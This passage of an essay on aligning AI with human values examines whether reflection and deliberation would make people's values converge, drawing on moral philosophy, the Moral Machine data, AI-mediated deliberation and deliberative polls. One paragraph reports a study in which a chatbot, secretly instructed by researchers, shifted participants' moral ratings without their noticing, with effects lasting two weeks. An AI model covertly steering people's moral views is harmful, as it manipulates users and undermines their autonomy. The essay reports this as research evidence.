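A more capable AI might make the results more stable by finding better compromises. In the example above, raising the compromise's value from 7 to 8 doubles the range of weights for which it wins. But the AI might also make the results less stable by finding policies that are extremely good for one side. If group 1 received 20 from policy A instead of 10, the compromise worth 8 would win only when the weight on group 1 was between 0.25 and about 0.33. At equal weights, A would win with an average of 11, although group 2 would get just 2.

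None of these studies can show which effect would be stronger. Ali and colleagues trained models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects of possible rules from people's past choices. The chatbots in these studies answered questions, and none had to pursue a goal for months or handle large resources. In such a role, two models that differ by a few points on a toxicity test might behave almost identically, or their differences might build up over many decisions.

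The studies also measured preferences about things people could judge quickly, such as a short answer or a choice between two patients. People have no similar experience of choosing between distant futures, and their answers may depend more on how a researcher asks. The discount rates Baum cites suggest that measured preferences about the future can vary enormously. Surveys cannot include people who have not yet been born, so reweighting the answers could not show how much those people's preferences would change the outcome.

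## Whether reflection would make people's values converge

Surveys and ratings record what people want now. Some of the disagreement in them might disappear if people knew more, noticed their own inconsistencies and had time to think. If all of it disappeared, every setting of the weights and thresholds would lead to the same goals.

### What full agreement would settle

Suppose that n people, after reflection, all give an option x the same score u(x) on one scale. If their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the weighted average is

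w₁u(x) + w₂u(x) + … + wₙu(x) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × u(x) = u(x)

If reflection led everyone to the same values, designers who disagreed about the weights would still rank the options identically. Thresholds would have no effect either, because either everyone or no one would approve of each principle. Who has standing would also matter less, since leaving out someone who agrees with the rest changes nothing.

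The scores have to be judgments about the whole outcome, not each person's own share. Two people who arrive at the same selfish principle through reflection still want conflicting outcomes, as in Kant's joke about the harmony between Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan.

When two options are close, the choice between them can still depend on how groups are weighted, even if reflection brings the groups near agreement. Suppose group 1 puts goal A 40 points ahead of goal B, and group 2 puts B 60 points ahead of A. A has the higher weighted total when group 1's weight is above 0.6. If reflection shrinks these gaps to 1 point and 1.5 points, the threshold is still 0.6, although the choice matters much less because the losing group now gives up at most 1.5 points instead of 60.

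Forethought doubts that the stakes would stay low. People with different values agree about health and wealth today because these help with almost any goal. A very capable AI could pursue the goals themselves, and then a life full of pleasure might look very different from a life full of satisfied preferences. Suppose group 1 puts a weight of 0.55 on pleasure and 0.45 on satisfied preferences, and group 2 does the reverse. A cure that adds 10 units of each scores 10 with both groups. A future with only 1,000 units of pleasure scores 550 with group 1 and 450 with group 2, so a small difference in values produces a gap of 100 points.

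Even so, each group would get 82 per cent of its best score in the other group's favourite future. Forethought makes the stronger claim that each side would probably lose most of the value it could have had because of the remaining disagreements. That would be true only if people cared very little about what the others are aiming for.

### Ideal advisers and stubborn disagreements

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully informed and rational people would converge in their moral judgments. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, he supports this partly by claiming that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, which he considers a good reason to expect more of it. The paper considers explanations of past agreement that do not involve objective moral facts.

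Pressure can explain why people's values converge. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, when the US government was pressing the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. We cannot infer from agreement reached under pressure what people would conclude if they reflected freely.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with what is good for each person separately. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A version of Lonnie with full information and no errors of reasoning would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton holds that the wishes of this ideal adviser determine what is good for Lonnie. But different people's advisers could all be perfectly informed and still favour different outcomes. To define what is morally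 right, Railton counts everyone's interests equally, so his theory still depends on a choice of weights.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias treat convergence as a prediction that can be tested against evidence. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), they ask whether moral disputes come from ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning, which reflection might correct. One example they discuss is the culture of honour in the American South. Researchers had sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones, but the regions did not differ over an applicant who had stolen cars. Doris and Plakias find no error that would explain the difference, and think such a disagreement could well survive under ideal conditions for reflection. Their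 evidence is indirect, because the employers had not reflected at length before replying.

Sharon Street doubts that removing errors would be enough to make values converge. She argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection shaped people's basic values, so creatures that evolved differently would have started from different values. She later discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values contain no contradiction or factual mistake, so more reflection would not change him. Real people share an evolutionary history, however, so they might still agree even if Street is right.

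Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, does not settle whether people's values would converge either. As *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out, a realist and an antirealist could both expect all humans' values to converge and disagree only about whether the result was true. They could also both expect lasting disagreement, with only the realist believing that one side was right.

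Forethought thinks moral realism makes shared beliefs more likely but does not guarantee shared action. The true morality might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate people to act, people may avoid learning what morality requires. If they don't, people may accept the truth and ignore it, just as many agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

Without independent moral truths, people have less to converge on. Forethought imagines two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement about the distant future, but designers choosing among a dozen principles for a chatbot need much less agreement than that.

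### Ways of reflecting

Baum argues that idealisation can lead people to extreme conclusions. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence but not good to benefit them that way. Benatar concludes that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he studied the question. The example does not prove that his new view is worse, since someone who accepts his argument would say that reflection had corrected him. But reflection did apparently take him further from what most people believe. Baum says that perhaps nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

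Designers would also have to choose and justify a method of reflection, because different methods could lead the same people to different endpoints. CEV is defined by what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", partly because Yudkowsky expects social life to make people nicer. Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, while individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Someone must also decide how long the process lasts and what happens to contradictions that remain. Forethought raises the further question of how far a person is willing to move from their starting views.

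*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans spent seven minutes on one of three tasks before discussing a policy in groups of three. Some wrote down their own reflections, some reflected by answering questions from a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, and some watched an unrelated video instead of reflecting.

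People who reflected alone held slightly more extreme views afterwards than those who watched the video. The group discussion then brought members' views closer together in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the distance between a group's most extreme members fell by 0.37 points in groups that had watched the video, 0.45 in those that had written and 0.56 in those that had used the chatbot. Seven minutes of writing is far less reflection than a philosopher does over a career, but the results fit Baum's point that the method matters.

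Whoever guides people's reflection can also affect whether their values converge. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes lasted for at least two weeks, yet participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. This persuasion brought the high and low ratings closer together, so agreement after a conversation with an AI may come from the AI's instructions rather than from better reasoning.

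### How far apart people start

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories on the Moral Machine website, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Overall, visitors preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

A clustering algorithm sorted 130 countries into three groups. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan and Indonesia, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin American countries and countries with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference than the others for saving humans over pets.

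These are mainly differences in how strongly people hold the same priorities. As with the food donations described earlier, people who weigh those priorities differently can make opposite choices, for example when a car can save either one child or two old people.

The clusters describe people's views before reflection, since the website did not ask anyone to study or discuss the arguments. Its visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Some differences also varied with local conditions. For example, visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed the road illegally. Reflection might remove that difference, or people might conclude that different rules suit different places.

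### Agreement after AI mediation

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI mediator could bring people in the United Kingdom closer together. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system developed out of the 2022 consensus-writing experiments, which compared three welfare functions.

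People in groups of about five privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to pick a shortlist, which the members then ranked themselves. They wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system revised it.

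The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. In the three main samples, which had 1,692 participants in total, the score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to a shift from 70–30 to 74–26. In the first sample, the share of groups whose members all supported the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

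Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change. Groups did converge when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so mediation itself may matter more than the AI.

Agreement within small groups doesn't mean that a population is converging. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour a policy, and random groups of five always adopt their majority's view. Every group ends up unanimous, but the population is still divided, with about 68 per cent of the groups in favour of the policy and 32 per cent against it.

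Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. On five, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups, although the evidence was weaker for three of the five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Groups can shift in the same direction without their members agreeing, as they did on asylum, where barely half the participants supported the change afterwards.

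The mediator also gives weights to members' views. When members disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that designers could amplify minority voices further by changing the rule for combining rankings. Designers who hope that deliberation will make weights unnecessary may therefore have to choose weights for the deliberation itself.

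### Longer discussions between opponents

Deliberative polls survey a random sample of people before and after giving them balanced information and time to discuss it. The organizers do not ask participants to reach a common decision. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. Participants discussed 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys.

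Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. The table shows the gap between the parties' average ratings of five of these, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.21 | 4.52 |
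| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.07 | 3.26 |

The gap between the parties narrowed on all five divisive immigration proposals. On refugees, both parties moved against the proposal, and Republicans moved further. The last two gaps in the table grew, though not by a statistically significant amount. Large differences remained even where the parties came closer. The changes may not have lasted, since participants ultimately went back to their old views, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

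A weekend of discussion does not always reduce disagreement. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberative polls with 6,342 and 1,529 people across 32 countries. Opinions in the control groups, which did not deliberate, consistently became less spread out between the first survey and the second. Among people who did deliberate, opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers, roughly half of which reported more polarisation and half less.

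Discussion did change who agreed with whom. On more than 90 per cent of the questions in each poll, participants' positions relative to one another changed more in the deliberating group than in the control group. People can therefore seriously reconsider their views without converging.

People may also come to reason in more similar ways and still disagree about what to do. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri, 2026) describes research on 24 deliberative processes about subjects such as migration and climate change. In nine of them, discussion significantly improved the coherence of the participants' collective reasoning. Veri explains that people can come to agree on how different values lead to different policies and still prefer different policies.

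### From a few hours to unlimited reflection

Early progress towards agreement does not show where a long process would end. Suppose two groups start 6 points apart. In one case, each round of discussion removes a tenth of the remaining gap. In the other, 3 points of the gap are permanent, and each round removes a fifth of the rest. After one round, the gap is 5.4 in both cases. After two rounds, it is 4.86 in the first and 4.92 in the second, too small a difference for most surveys to detect. After 20 rounds, it is 0.7 in the first and 3.0 in the second.

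Reflection could also move people's values further apart. Forethought compares people who have done little moral reflection to walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Advanced technology could widen these differences, because people might alter their own minds or choose AI advisers with different training.

Researchers cannot yet fill the gap by simulating longer discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a small study of 20 people who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Discussion removed about three-quarters of the distance between participants with and without experience of job hunting. In two of the three simulated versions, AI agents standing in for the same people reproduced only about a third of that convergence,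 so they understated agreement here, although agents had overstated it on the reasoning task.

Short studies can still help identify what a disagreement rests on. If people's views change when they learn certain facts, and the change lasts, the dispute was at least partly factual. A harder test of convergence would have people from very different starting points reflect for months, some alone and some in groups, with different guides. Agreement across all those conditions would be much better evidence than agreement within a single group.

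People might still reject the result. Forethought suspects that many would see their idealised selves as alien and reject their advice, especially if the reasons were as hard to explain as the importance of online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest. An AI also needs goals while people are still reflecting, so its designers have to decide how much weight to give people's present wishes and how much agreement to require before the AI does anything irreversible.
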